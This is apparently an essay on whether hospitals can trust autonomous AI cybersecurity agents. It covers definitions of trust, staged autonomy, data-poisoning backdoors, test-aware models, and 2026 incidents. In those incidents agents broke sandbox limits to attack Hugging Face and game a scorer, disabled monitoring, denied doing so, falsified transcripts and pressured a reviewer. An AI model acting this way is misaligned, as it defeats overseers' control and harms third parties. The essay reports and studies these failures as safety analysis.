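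The power to stop the agent limits the harm but doesn't undo it. If an attacker takes over a hospital's agent and makes it disconnect two computers a minute, an analyst who notices after five minutes has ten computers to restore, while one who notices after forty minutes has eighty. The hospital has control in both cases by the definition of Taddeo and colleagues, but in the second case, patients could be harmed because their nurses couldn't read the drug orders during those forty minutes.

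When the head of the centre grants the permission, she accepts this exposure, whatever she calls it. She also has to judge how likely a takeover is, which is part of the assessment that Taddeo and colleagues consider difficult. They could reply that control reduces the possible loss, so a rough judgement is good enough. This is a good reply, but it makes their conclusion a matter of degree, because the hospital still needs some confidence in a controlled agent, though less than in an uncontrolled one.

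Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, doubts that people should try to step in while an agent is fighting an attack. He describes software, developed from a NATO research project, that would defend a vehicle or other machine after attackers had cut its communications. He compares the human supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger is out of practice and probably less alert than the car's software. Kott thinks a person is even less likely to intervene successfully in cyber-defence, where events are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. He would have supervisors observe the agent over time and then deliberately change its goals and constraints while it keeps running.

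Kott's argument rests on an analogy between the hospital and the car, but the car has to swerve immediately, while the decision to isolate a hospital computer can often wait for a phone call. An analyst may have information that the agent lacks, for instance that a surgeon is using the computer. Kott is more convincing about ransomware that spreads within seconds. He also insists on comparing the harm an agent might do with the losses if it does nothing, and an analyst who blocks an isolation can cause such losses.

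Kott disagrees with Taddeo and colleagues less than it appears, because changing an agent's constraints is a form of control. The constant monitoring that Taddeo and colleagues want also does not have to involve a person approving each action.

### Whether policy should try to raise trust

In 2019, a US executive order called for national standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy AI, and an international committee was working on ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Taddeo and colleagues object that these and similar initiatives all aim to elicit people's trust. They accept that trust helps people adopt new technology. But because trust in their sense means giving up control, they conclude that standards designed to elicit it are risky.

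This conclusion depends heavily on how trust is defined. An official who wants "trustworthy AI" may still want it monitored. The European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which Taddeo and colleagues criticise, list human oversight as a requirement. They also say the initiatives are too new to assess. An Oxford Internet Institute press release, *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), makes the stronger claim that trust-based standards typically involve little or no control over how AI performs its tasks.

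Their worry is reasonable even without the definition. Suppose the agent is certified after passing a robustness test, and the head of the centre cancels night-time monitoring as a result. If the test covered only known attacks, the hospital may now be in more danger. Users' trust would have risen, but the agent would be no better at withstanding attacks. It is therefore better for policy to aim at making agents perform well under attack than at raising trust, since people can still come to trust an agent because it performs well.

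Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" against philosophers who think machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust. They propose treating trust in AI as distinct from trust between people, and using the term to cover the ethics of how people design and use AI. This broader meaning is useful because an agent could isolate the right computers every time and still send patients' records to a company that has no right to see them. Such an agent could still be called "reliable" in the sense of Taddeo and colleagues. But a vendor could also earn the "trustworthy" label with a good privacy policy and let customers assume that its agent is hard to attack. A certificate could avoid this by reporting privacy and resistance to attack separately.

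### Loosening supervision in stages

Organisations can choose a level of supervision between approving every action and supervising none. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for security operations centres, adapted from a standard for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who isolates an infected computer | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts | Everything |
| 1 | Analysts, on the AI's recommendation | Decide each case |
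| 2 | The AI, except for critical servers | Approve critical actions |
| 3 | The AI | Review its work; step in when it reports doubt or a new kind of attack |
| 4 | The AI, which also starts the recovery | Audit and set policy |

An organisation starts the AI at a low level of autonomy and raises it as the AI performs well. A new malware detector, for example, might only observe until analysts had confirmed its accuracy. This partly answers both sides of the dispute. The head of the centre gets the experience that Mayer and colleagues say builds trust, without taking a large risk at the start. She also keeps the controls that Taddeo and colleagues demand while she knows little about the agent.

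Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for autonomy, A, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust, all on the same scale, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T).

Let both weights and trust in the agent be 0.5. Isolating a laptop, with complexity and risk both at 0.4, gets an autonomy of 0.8, which is Level 3. Shutting down the medication system, with complexity at 0.8 and risk at the maximum of 1, gets 0.55, which is Level 2, so the agent has to ask first. These results seem sensible.

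When trust rises to 0.9, the autonomy for shutting down the medication system becomes 0.91, which is Level 4, although a wrong shutdown is as dangerous as before. At a trust of 1, the agent gets full autonomy for every task, however great the risk.

A backdoored agent could also earn high trust. Mohsin and colleagues calculate an AI's trust score, T, as a weighted average of how well it explains itself, its performance history, and how certain it is. An agent with a dormant backdoor might score 0.9 for explanation, 1 for its spotless history and 0.8 for certainty. With equal weights, its trust score is 0.9, enough to put it in charge of the medication system. Taddeo and colleagues describe this danger, and the formula does not prevent it.

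The written framework is more cautious than the formula, because even at Level 3 the AI refers critical cases to people. The hospital could make this explicit by setting a maximum level for each action that no amount of trust can raise. The maximum would depend on how much harm the action could do before someone stopped it and whether staff could reverse it. Actions on laptops might go up to Level 3, while actions on the medication system stayed at Level 2 until nurses had another way to read the drug orders.

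The hospital also has to decide how much experience justifies a move to the next level. If the agent proposes 300 isolations without a mistake, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate is below 1 per cent, because an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This estimate assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so it covers ordinary mistakes but not an attacker's tricks. At two proposed isolations a week, collecting 300 cases would take almost three years.

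The vendor will probably replace the language model before then, and the record will describe an agent that the hospital no longer uses. The hospital could replay old incidents to the new model and have some evidence about its ordinary mistakes within a day or so. Whenever the model changes, the head of the centre should move the agent back a level until the hospital has that evidence, and the contract should require the vendor to tell her about each change.

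## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, the head of the hospital's security operations centre can trust the agent only if she perceives it to act with volition, meaning that it chooses what it does. They say that a farmer takes a risk on the weather without trusting it, because the farmer has no relationship with an identifiable "other party". That reason does not apply to the agent, which can be identified by its name, version number and account on the hospital's network. If nobody can trust it, the obstacle must be volition.

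Since the condition is about perception, two analysts can leave the agent in charge of the same computers even if only one of them trusts it. The one who trusts it believes the agent makes choices, and the other sees it as an elaborate filter. We can't use the definition to find out which is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust distinguishes whether trust is justified from whether it is plausible. Trust is plausible when the conditions necessary for it exist. Philosophers who deny that people can trust AI usually mean that these conditions don't exist. If they are right, a perfect record would be an excellent reason to rely on an AI system but wouldn't make it possible to trust the system.

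### Betrayal and disappointment

Discussions usually start from Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates it with a lecturer who relies on a colleague walking past her door at five to twelve every day as her signal to leave for class. If he doesn't pass one day, she may be disappointed, but she can't reasonably criticise him. If he had promised to knock and then didn't, she would feel betrayed, because she had trusted him. Baier thought people can rely on objects but not trust them. On this view, the hospital relies on a smoke detector but trusts the engineer who signed its inspection certificate.

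*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. It responds to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. In Ryan's account, a trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable to its actions. The trustor also expects the trustee to act out of goodwill or because it ought to, and may feel betrayed if it fails.

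Ryan accepts that AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but denies that it can meet the other two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Coleman treats trust as a bet on the trustee, which requires neither goodwill nor obligation, so Ryan would call it reliance. Ryan confines his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, whereas the hospital's agent runs on a general language model. The difference matters little, because a system can handle many tasks without having emotions or responsibilities.

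The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks people can have a "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners, whatever the machines are really like. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced, and that it may deceive people about what AI can do and help companies obscure their own responsibility.

Baier's emphasis on goodwill has lost support among philosophers. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for his professionalism without expecting any goodwill from him. This example does little to show that the agent can be trusted, because the doctor still has professional obligations that he can fail to meet. Katherine Hawley's account also seems to rule out trusting the agent. For her, trusting someone means taking him to have made a commitment and relying on him to fulfil it. The agent can print the sentence "I will leave the dialysis machines connected",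 but if it then disconnects them, the hospital will demand an explanation from the vendor.

Karen Jones's account is harder to apply. She holds that trustworthy people treat the fact that others count on them as a reason to do what they expect. Suppose the hospital tells the agent in its instructions that the night shift is counting on it to spare the dialysis machines, and the agent then disconnects fewer of them. The fact that people count on the agent has changed its behaviour. A critic could say that the instruction was merely an input, like the setting on a thermostat, and that having a reason requires understanding or concern. That may be right, but the critic would need to explain what understanding is and why the agent lacks it.

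### Trust in things that have no will

Researchers in information systems have mostly been unconvinced by the argument that people can only rely on machines, not trust them. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, quote an earlier paper's claim that "People trust people, not technology" and reject it as extreme. They argue that trusting means making oneself vulnerable to a person or an object, whether or not it has a will. Someone who needs brain surgery mainly wants to know how skilled the surgeon is, because almost every surgeon tries to operate well. They see no reason why trust in a machine can't rest on what the machine can do, if trust in a surgeon can rest on skill.

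They therefore replace Mayer and colleagues' three qualities with ones that suit technology. Functionality replaces ability and means the technology has the features a task requires. Reliability replaces integrity and means it works consistently. Helpfulness replaces benevolence and means it gives users adequate help, for example through a help menu. A pilot choosing between a co-pilot and an autopilot would consider whether the co-pilot is willing to fly, but only whether the autopilot can.

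The surgeon's motives matter little to the choice only because patients can take good motives for granted. The head of the centre can't take the agent's good motives for granted, so she has to ask about the people who built it. McKnight and colleagues also point out that people commonly say they trust their email system or an aircraft's radar. This is weaker evidence, since people also say they trust the weather to hold.

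In *Trust in a specific technology* (2011), McKnight, Carter and colleagues tested questionnaire measures of trust in technology. They checked, among other things, that the measures were distinct from one another and related to other variables as their theory predicted. The results support the idea that people hold separate beliefs about different qualities of a technology. Baier could accept this and reply that the beliefs concern reliance rather than trust. Choosing to measure human or technical qualities doesn't settle the matter either, because, according to *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011), researchers had measured trust in technology both ways and both seemed to work.

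The dispute is partly about which definition of trust to use. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey, 2022) lists definitions from several fields. One, written for AI, requires a meaningful risk and a belief that things will probably go well. Another, written for personal relationships, requires confidence in the other person's motives. Trust in the hospital's agent easily meets the first definition but may never meet the second.

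Nguyen replies differently. He accepts that trust is more than reliance and that feeling betrayed is a sign of it, but he argues that people can trust objects by relying on them without questioning their reliability. A person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it before each step. On a pavement she thinks about something else, and if the pavement collapses, she feels more than disappointment. Nguyen compares this to the shock of being let down by one's own memory or shaking hands. People make objects they trust part of how they think and act, so when one fails, it feels as if part of themselves has failed.

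In Nguyen's sense, trust is a disposition that comes in degrees, and an occasional doubt doesn't end it. An analyst who used to open every alert the agent marked as harmless, and now goes straight to the urgent ones, has come to trust its ranking, perhaps without ever deciding to. A second analyst who reads the ranking but still opens a sample of the alerts marked harmless also relies on the agent but trusts it less.

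Nguyen convincingly describes how people treat familiar tools, but his account doesn't refute Ryan. He presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in people, and he doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism. His account also differs from that of Mayer and colleagues, who require the trustor to recognise the risk. The first analyst no longer thinks about the risk, so her attitude is closer to what Luhmann called confidence. This also makes her an easier target for an attacker who can get the alerts he triggers marked as harmless.

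*Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) draws on Wittgenstein to describe a basic trust that people have before they can form justified beliefs. They have this trust in objects and their surroundings as well as in each other, and it requires neither goodwill nor commitment. A new analyst who learned what an attack looks like from the agent's verdicts might come to trust the agent in roughly this way, and would then find it hard to notice its mistakes.

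Morin-Martel (2026) argues in *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude* that trust based on a belief in the trustee's trustworthiness always involves a kind of respect for the trustee. It is unclear whether anyone could respect the hospital's agent in this way. The analysts may admire its speed, but people also admire a watch's accuracy, and few would say they respect a watch as they respect an honest colleague.

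### The people behind the system

Sanford Goldberg, whose view Nguyen discusses, suggests that when a designed object fails us, our complaint is really against its designers. On this view, the hospital could be trusting the AI company that trained the language model, the vendor that built the agent, its own engineers who set the agent's permissions, and any regulator that approved the agent. These are all people or groups of people who can make promises, break them and be held responsible. They therefore meet the volition condition, and even Ryan could agree that the hospital trusts them.

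McKnight and colleagues' model includes something similar called "structural assurance", the belief that a technology will probably work because guarantees, contracts, support or other safeguards exist. A head of security who knows little about the agent might grant it a permission because the vendor has promised to pay for any damage.

Researchers in information systems have studied trust in people much more than trust in technology. Lacity, Schuetz and colleagues (2023), in *IT's a Matter of Trust*, reviewed 214 articles, some of which assessed more than one kind of trust, and counted 218 assessments of trust in people, organisations or groups, 75 of trust in technology, and 12 of trust in institutional safeguards. Hospitals that depend on certificates and regulators therefore have little of this research to draw on.

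However, trust in the makers can't replace a judgement about the product. In Nguyen's example, a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since it was made, even if the manufacturer was careful and honest. He adds that the makers of some machine-learning systems don't understand how their products work. The vendor may sincerely believe that its agent spares medical devices and be wrong. The agent may also have changed since delivery, if it keeps notes on past cases and some of those notes are false.

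### Ability, integrity and benevolence in an agent

Ability is the easiest component of trustworthiness to apply to AI. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, agree that it translates reasonably well, but write that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". They count reliability as part of ability, whereas McKnight and colleagues replace integrity with reliability. Haritz and colleagues' classification is more convincing, because an agent that recognises ransomware on one occasion and misses it on another lacks skill rather than principle.

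Mayer and colleagues also note that a person's ability can change while their skills stay the same. A mentor who knew how to advance a junior colleague's career becomes less able to do so when top management changes its philosophy. Similarly, if the hospital merges with another and takes over its computers, the agent may be as skilled as before but much less able to protect the network.

Integrity is harder to apply to an AI agent, because it concerns a trustee's principles, and we need not assume the agent has any. But the agent does have limits, such as a list of computers it may disconnect, and it can keep to them or not. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, suggest defining an AI agent's integrity as staying within what its user has authorised.

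In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. OpenClaw can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average ratings were as follows.

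| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected to this in their comments. The assignment check caused no such reaction, although Pochampally and colleagues had rated it as the task with the highest stakes. They think this is because the agent only identified the right file, which the student could verify before acting, whereas an email reaches another person and can't be unsent. They call the students' reaction "delegation regret", which a user feels when an agent acts without her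 authorisation, even if it acts competently.

The students also thought the agent did worst on the email, so poor writing may explain part of the drop in trust. Poor work is less likely to explain the wish to approve in advance, because few students wanted to approve the schedule in advance, although it had the second-lowest rating for success. All the students did the tasks in the same order, so their reactions may also have changed with practice. The study didn't measure integrity, and its results don't show that students thought the agent had any.

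It is also unclear whether the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The agent had therefore obeyed that student's instruction and violated a limit the student had never stated. An experienced human assistant might have guessed the limit. The hospital can't count on an agent to guess, so it has to write down which actions need approval, including those a person has already requested in general terms.

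Keeping to limits is not enough to show integrity, since a lock does that too. Unlike a lock, however, an agent can often complete a task in several ways, some of which are outside its limits. Agents differ in how often they use a forbidden one, and several did so in reported incidents in 2026. We can describe and test this tendency without deciding whether the agent has principles.

For such a test, the hospital should record the commands that its control program blocks. If the agent tries to disconnect a dialysis machine eleven times in a month and the program blocks every attempt, the agent hasn't kept to its limits, even though no patient was harmed. Mayer and colleagues also count agreement between a person's words and actions as a sign of integrity, and the hospital can check this by comparing the agent's reports with the network's logs. One student in the OpenClaw study complained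 that the agent had created an extra file without mentioning it. A similar omission in a hospital could leave analysts searching for the source of a fault that the agent had caused.

Someone else may also be responsible when an agent breaks a limit. Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager who seems to contradict his earlier decisions. His staff doubt his integrity until they learn that his superiors ordered the change. If the vendor gives the agent hidden instructions to collect more data than the hospital agreed to, the hospital should doubt the vendor's integrity.

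### Whether benevolence adds anything

McKnight and colleagues replace benevolence with helpfulness, which leaves out whether the trustee wishes the trustor well. A product can have an excellent help menu and still steer customers towards features they don't need. Lee and See instead use the purpose for which designers built the system. This is closer to benevolence because it raises the question of whose interests the system serves.

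Even so, an agent may serve different interests from those it was built to serve, since training doesn't always produce the behaviour that designers want. The hospital could test this with cases in which its interests conflict with the vendor's. Suppose engineers give the agent 200 security problems, each of which a free settings change would solve as well as a paid extra from the vendor. If the agent recommends the paid extra for 150 of them and independent experts recommend it for 20, the agent's advice favours the vendor. Whether the vendor intended this or trained the agent on its own sales documents without thinking about the effect, the hospital has reason to discount the advice.

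The test should also include patients' interests. Benevolence in the 1995 model is directed at the trustor, who is here the head of the centre. An agent could serve her well by preventing every incident that would embarrass her department, while disconnecting wards more often than patients' safety justifies.

One could object that this reduces benevolence to a pattern of behaviour, when people value it as a sign of how someone will act in situations nobody foresaw. A mentor who cares about a junior colleague will look after her interests in circumstances that no contract mentions. Losing that sign matters for an agent, because tests can't cover every such circumstance. It would be worth knowing whether an AI system could care about patients, but there is no agreed way to find out. A friendly tone is poor evidence because a vendor can train an agent to have one.

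The hospital also probably shouldn't want a mentor's benevolence from its agent. Mentors give help that nobody asked for, and an agent would be doing the same if, against its instructions, it disconnected a ward to protect patients from an attack it suspected. It might be right, but the nurses would have had no chance to print the drug orders first. When an agent has power over a hospital's network, giving unrequested help conflicts with keeping to authorised limits, and the limits should usually take priority. The agent can still report what it suspects and ask for permission.

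### Blame and evidence in the hospital

Suppose the agent mistakes a backup for ransomware and shuts down the pharmacy's server, and a patient gets the wrong dose. If the vendor saw the same mistake in its tests but left it out of its report, the hospital has good reason to feel betrayed. If the vendor disclosed the mistake and the head of the centre granted the permission anyway, she and the managers who approved it have to explain why. If the hospital's engineers gave the agent an administrator's password that let it bypass the control program, they share the blame. Blaming the agent would not compensate the patient or give anyone a reason to be more careful.

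Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. It doesn't have to, since a manager who trusts an employee with the accounts still answers to the owners for that choice. But an agent can't take part of the blame as an employee can, so if the hospital replaces an analyst with an agent, the analyst's share of responsibility may end up with nobody. The contract should therefore state who is responsible for each kind of failure before the agent gets its permission.

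The hospital needs the same evidence about the agent whether it says it trusts the agent or only relies on it. It should ask for the agent's error rates on each kind of computer, the commands that the agent's limits blocked, any differences between the agent's reports and the logs, and the results of tests in which the vendor's interests conflicted with the hospital's. It should also ask how soon the vendor told customers about earlier failures, what the vendor earns from the agent's recommendations, and whether the vendor has ever paid for damage. If time is short, the vendor's record of admitting failures is probably the best place to start, because much of the other evidence will come from the vendor.

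## Whether trustworthiness can be assessed when someone may attack the system

The error rates, logs and test results that the hospital should ask for describe what the agent has already done. They are a good guide to its ordinary mistakes, but an attacker looks for cases the agent will get wrong, and its record may contain none of those. This is largely why Taddeo and colleagues thought trustworthiness could not be properly assessed. The other positions also depend on such an assessment, because nobody can accept vulnerability for good reasons, or match trust to reliability, without some way of judging the trustee.

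### Why a good record is weaker evidence

Suppose the head of the security operations centre thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent has a backdoor. Over the next year the agent judges 10,000 alerts, none of which contains the trigger, and makes 20 mistakes. An agent with the backdoor and one without it were equally likely to produce this record. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(record | backdoor) / P(record | no backdoor) = odds before × 1.

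Her estimate should therefore still be 2 per cent. The record is good evidence that the agent's ordinary error rate is about 0.2 per cent, but it is not evidence about the backdoor. A year without a known attack is some reassurance only if she thinks an attacker would have used the trigger by now, and if she would have noticed the attack.

People may not notice the worst failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about failures such as agents overstepping their authority or misreporting what they had done. The users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. These are opinions rather than a count of missed failures, but they suggest that a record compiled from users' complaints will make an agent seem more reliable than it is.

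An attacker also changes the value of checking. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, a $15 check saved the hospital only $8 on average. Now let an attacker choose one alert in 1,000. The agent always misjudges that alert, the mistake costs $500,000, and analysts still catch 80 per cent of errors. A check then saves

0.999 × $8 + 0.001 × 0.8 × $500,000 ≈ $408,

or about 27 times its cost. The agent's overall error rate has risen only to 0.3 per cent, which is still below the 0.375 per cent at which checking paid in the original example. A manager who watched only the error rate would see no reason to start checking.

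The result doesn't depend much on the invented figures. Checking is worthwhile if the attacker chooses more than about one alert in 57,000. An attacker who can fool the agent may also fool the analyst, but if the attacker chooses one alert in 1,000, checking is still worthwhile as long as analysts catch more than about 1.4 per cent of the attacker's alerts.

If the hospital doesn't have the resources to check everything, it can check a random tenth, so that the attacker doesn't know which alerts are safe to exploit. Each attempt then has an 8 per cent chance of being caught, and he has a 57 per cent chance of being caught at least once in ten attempts.

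### Tampering with the training data

Developers collect much of a language model's training data from the public web, where attackers can plant documents. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make the largest models the hardest to corrupt. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

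Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, which still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to control 0.1 per cent.

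In another experiment, they further trained a finished model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as an untampered one on standard tests.

Gibberish output that appears only on certain inputs is a failure of ability. Complying with forbidden requests is a failure of integrity, which here means keeping to authorised limits. Ordinary tests would probably miss both, because the testers don't know which inputs trigger them.

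Souly and colleagues did not show that an attacker could do this to a commercial model. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives later safety training, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. The behaviours they planted were also simple, and teaching an agent to overlook one kind of attack on a hospital might take many more documents. Still, the hospital can't assume that the size of its vendor's training data protects it.

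### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model's test results can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it, because the model may be able to distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real sessions and asked which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models were not far behind American ones by June 2026.

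Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted. A model's answers won't show this either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on an advanced model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

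*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that models can behave better when they recognise a test. The task offered a tempting way to cheat. When the instructions said that the task measured agents' behaviour, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

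Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study with the opposite result. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded in only 23 per cent, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

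Fable 5.2 seems to have failed on integrity, because it followed the rules much more often when told that its behaviour was being measured. The OpenAI models' failure is closer to one of ability, because they misread the situation. In both cases, the head of the centre can't assume that a test result will hold on the night shift, or tell in advance whether it is too high or too low.

Making tests more realistic helps, but OpenAI warns that even replays of real conversations can contain inconsistencies that a model can detect. The hospital could instead let the agent recommend responses to live alerts but not carry them out. Its engineers could then stage harmless, unannounced mock attacks on the real network.

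### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data and credentials. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity.

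OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

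The agents had ability but lacked integrity, and some recognised the limit they were crossing. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and another stopped over the same worry but continued when a fellow agent told it to. A few agents refused to take part. Because agents in the same tests behaved so differently, a few well-behaved runs would have been poor evidence of how agents behaved in the others.

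AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident later that month in AISI's own tests. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer. He refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

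Both organisations had removed safeguards that customers' systems normally have. OpenAI later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the reviewer was part of the exercise, it misjudged its situation, which is partly a failure of ability.

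Some smaller incidents may be more relevant to a hospital because they occurred in everyday work. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitoring during routine programming tasks, and that one denied having done so. Infobae describes a case at OpenAI in which an agent that had been told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, turned off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. The hospital can't rely on an agent's own account to tell whether it misunderstood an instruction, which is a failure of ability, or made a false denial, which is a failure of integrity.

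### What outside scrutiny can establish

Investigators can learn a great deal about a failure if they get enough access. METR read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, so it could establish what the agents were trying to achieve as well as what they did. It also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small ways. The hospital should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't change them.

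METR acknowledges several limits to its investigation. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report discloses any removals that were important to its conclusions. METR couldn't run the main model and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it admits it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. For a thorough investigation, METR wants to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

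A company's own incident report can show a hospital how the company handles warnings, which no test would reveal, as well as how its models behave. For example, OpenAI admits that an internal team saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was. Such reports can't provide a failure rate, however, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported.

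Developers can audit AI models for faults before those faults do harm. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for faults in its models, and Infobae reports that the agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Russian-language news report, notes that these audits don't show how often a fault occurs in real use. Audits can also miss faults, so finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

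Outside testers can also compare products. This is useful because, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out, companies still do much of the testing of their own models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing firm Gray Swan. Attacks that hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against one Nvidia model and 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A hospital should clearly prefer an agent built on the Gemini model. But if each attempt had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent thirty emails would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

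Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may eventually let testers detect when a model is aware of a test but doesn't mention it. Heidari and colleagues found that a simple detector could distinguish tests from real conversations by reading the internal activity of six models with public weights. Its best score was above 0.7 for every model on the scale that Li and colleagues use, although at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign that the model was aware of a test. But a score of 0.7 still leaves many errors, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The hospital's vendor also can't use the method if it rents a model whose internal activity it can't see.

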